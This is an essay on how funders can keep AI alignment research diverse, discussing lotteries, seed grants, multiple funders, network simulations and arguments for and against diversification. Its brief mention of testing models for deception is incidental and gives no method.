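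In the multiplicative view, people will direct and judge research that AI carries out, and their understanding limits how much of it they can use, so doubling their understanding doubles the useful output. AI would then greatly multiply the benefit of learning a subject now, and of developing ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete.

Where AI multiplies the output of human experts, a field with no experts gets nothing from AI. That gives funders a reason to keep a few specialists in a field even when they produce little, especially if the field would be slow to rebuild. For example, if a field can at most double every two years because newcomers need teachers, ten specialists could become 100 in under seven years, but two would need more than eleven.

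One commenter on the post doubted that a shortage of knowledgeable supervisors would last long. The commenter thought better scalable oversight would do more for almost any agenda, because developers could then use stronger AI systems as researchers at the same risk. Someone replied that nobody can yet estimate that risk scientifically, and that doing so would require the fundamental research in dispute.

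The discussion also usefully identified three kinds of problem that people could prioritise today: those that block the safe use of AI systems as researchers, those that AI will do little to speed up, and those that a few years of human effort could make easy to hand over to AI. The commenter's example of the third kind was the Alignment Research Center's theory. Even with a short deadline, theorists could realistically aim to turn a vague question into one whose answers a machine can check.

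Each view has some evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well with a human researcher's starting idea as without one, which fits the additive view for failures with good benchmarks. Formal mathematics looks more multiplicative, because someone who understands the subject still has to confirm that a machine has proved the right theorem. So the case for keeping human specialists is probably strongest in agendas whose results are hard to score.

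### Ways to keep approaches alive

The simplest remedy is for funders to give most of their money to the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for others, as Wu and O'Connor suggest. This resembles a good strategy for playing several slot machines, which is to mostly play the one that looks best but sometimes try the rest. Scientists cannot switch as easily as gamblers, so Wu and O'Connor recommend long-term support for a few laboratories that stay with less promising work. The evidence comes mostly from models. Researchers in these laboratories are less likely to discover anything, and Wu and O'Connor think funders may owe them some compensation.

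Small seed grants let funders take a first look at many ideas. Timaeus began with one and later attracted far larger sums, but a single success picked in hindsight is little evidence of how often such grants work. Seed grants suit ideas that a small team can test in about a year, but not a theory that takes a decade.

Another option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weakest proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots for the rest. Suppose 100 proposals are good enough, the funder can afford 60, and the reviewers rank five theoretical proposals last. A funder that strictly follows the ranking funds none of the five, while one that draws lots among all 100 funds three of them on average. The five would not benefit from a lottery used only to break ties, or from any lottery if the reviewers had already rejected them.

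The philosopher Shahar Avin has studied lotteries with simulations based on the landscape models. According to *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding?*, Avin concluded that a community is most productive when funders combine peer review with a lottery. Avin also accepts that such models are fairly abstract and that a real policy must deal with cost and fairness. *Mavericks and Lotteries* describes three programmes that already use chance in choosing novel projects: the Explorer Grants and Seed Projects in New Zealand, and the Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! in Germany. These programmes show that funders can run a lottery, but not that lotteries lead to better science.

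Roumbanis (2024), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, goes further and argues for dropping the competition between proposals, which takes up a lot of researchers' time. This seems unwise for alignment. Some proposals could help people get around safeguards or make AI more capable, so somebody should read each proposal before it is funded.

Having several funders can also preserve variety, because an agenda that one overlooks may appeal to another. If each of three funders has a 30% chance of missing a good agenda and they judge independently, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. If they share the same advisers and favourite benchmarks, the figure could be close to 30%. Wu and O'Connor also want funders to coordinate, so that when one puts all its money into a topic, others fund different topics. But funders who consult each other about gaps may also adopt each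 other's opinions. Having several funders would also mean that applicants have to write more proposals.

Researchers can keep their judgments independent by delaying the exchange of results. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams worked in isolation to make images of a black hole, using different methods, and then compared the results. The images were similar, and the isolation made it less likely that this was because one team had copied another's mistake. Alignment teams could do the same when they test whether a model is deceptive. Wu and O'Connor support this kind of temporary isolation but, like Rosenstock and colleagues, reject a general policy of less communication. Even a temporary delay would be dangerous if a team found a serious flaw in a model that people were already using.

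Companies already delay sharing results, or never share them. Wu and O'Connor discuss a model in which a small group reads everyone else's results but keeps its own secret. The group tends to reach the truth more often, because the rest of the community has less evidence and spends longer exploring poor options. Wu and O'Connor would require companies to publish after a set period. The requirement might make companies do less research, but if it worked, outside alignment researchers could avoid dead ends that a company had already found.

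Jonard and colleagues compared five things that affect whether a community settles too early: how many links it has, how many members, how strong their initial beliefs are, how they learn, and whether weak ties connect different parts of it. In alignment, more members would mean training more people, who would also produce more evidence. Researchers with strong initial beliefs will keep working through a few bad results, but they may also continue after they should stop. A better way of learning could be to keep testing the method that looks worse, but less often as evidence builds up. Jonard and colleagues found that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources, so each of these changes would require some.

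Weak ties look like the most practical of the five for alignment. In the 2024 simulations, a community of 96 did especially well when it was divided into close groups of 12 to 24, with about a tenth of all links rewired at random. Each group could develop its own opinion, and the others could still correct it. Average accuracy can mislead, however. Among 48 researchers in the same simulations, an average of about 80% used the better method in both a very sparse network and a dense one. In the sparse network most people were nearly always right, while in the dense one everybody was wrong about a quarter of the time. Alignment researchers should prefer the sparse network if a minority with the right method could still persuade the others, or at least keep the method available.

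*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms for maintaining diversity work the same way, by widening the search or delaying agreement. If so, using several at once may mostly add to the delay, and funders with a short deadline should choose whichever takes the least time. A reserved budget does not slow down anyone working on the main agendas, although it takes money from those agendas.

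### The case against diversifying on purpose

Bad ideas are much more common than good ones, so a funder who wants variety for its own sake will fund many bad ideas. If B's premise had a 3% chance of being true instead of 30%, B could never add more than 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success. Funding for B should then wait until A had six teams if r were 50%, or 76 teams if r were 5%. Funders cannot measure these probabilities, and people who propose unusual ideas have reason to overestimate them.

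Diversifying also leaves fewer mentors in each agenda. Twelve experienced researchers split between two agendas can check each other's work and keep going if somebody leaves. If each had a separate agenda, any departure could end one, and students would have nobody else to ask. Researchers rewarded for novelty also learn to describe ordinary work as new and to avoid repeating experiments. Wu and O'Connor add that variety can last too long, since some groups may never give up a poor theory. Where a question is settled, funders might do better to cut support for fringe work.

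Agreement can also be a sign that researchers have learned something. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an alignment theorist, said that people's views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. Wentworth cited Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, saying that the three of them had come from very different directions and were now working on basically the same problem, which was what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. If experience leads people to the same bottleneck, paying some of them to work on something else would be a mistake.

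Such agreement is stronger evidence when researchers reach it independently. Suppose one of ten problems is the real bottleneck. Three researchers each have a 40% chance of identifying it, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If they choose independently and all pick the same problem, there is a 96% chance that it is the right one. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 40%.

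Wentworth's three researchers were probably somewhere in between, since they started from different points but belonged to a small field where people read each other's work. Wentworth also chose the example after the fact, so it would leave out researchers who had reached different conclusions. Researchers can also agree about a problem without being close to solving it. When asked in the same interview what the field did not yet know about alignment, Wentworth replied, "I don't even know which things we don't know."

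The argument applies less well to the much larger group that has converged on experiments with large models. Many of them share employers, mentors, tools and benchmarks, so their agreement reflects fewer independent judgments than there are people. They may still be right, but a funder would learn more from one experimenter who seriously tried to build a theory and gave up than from ten who never considered it.
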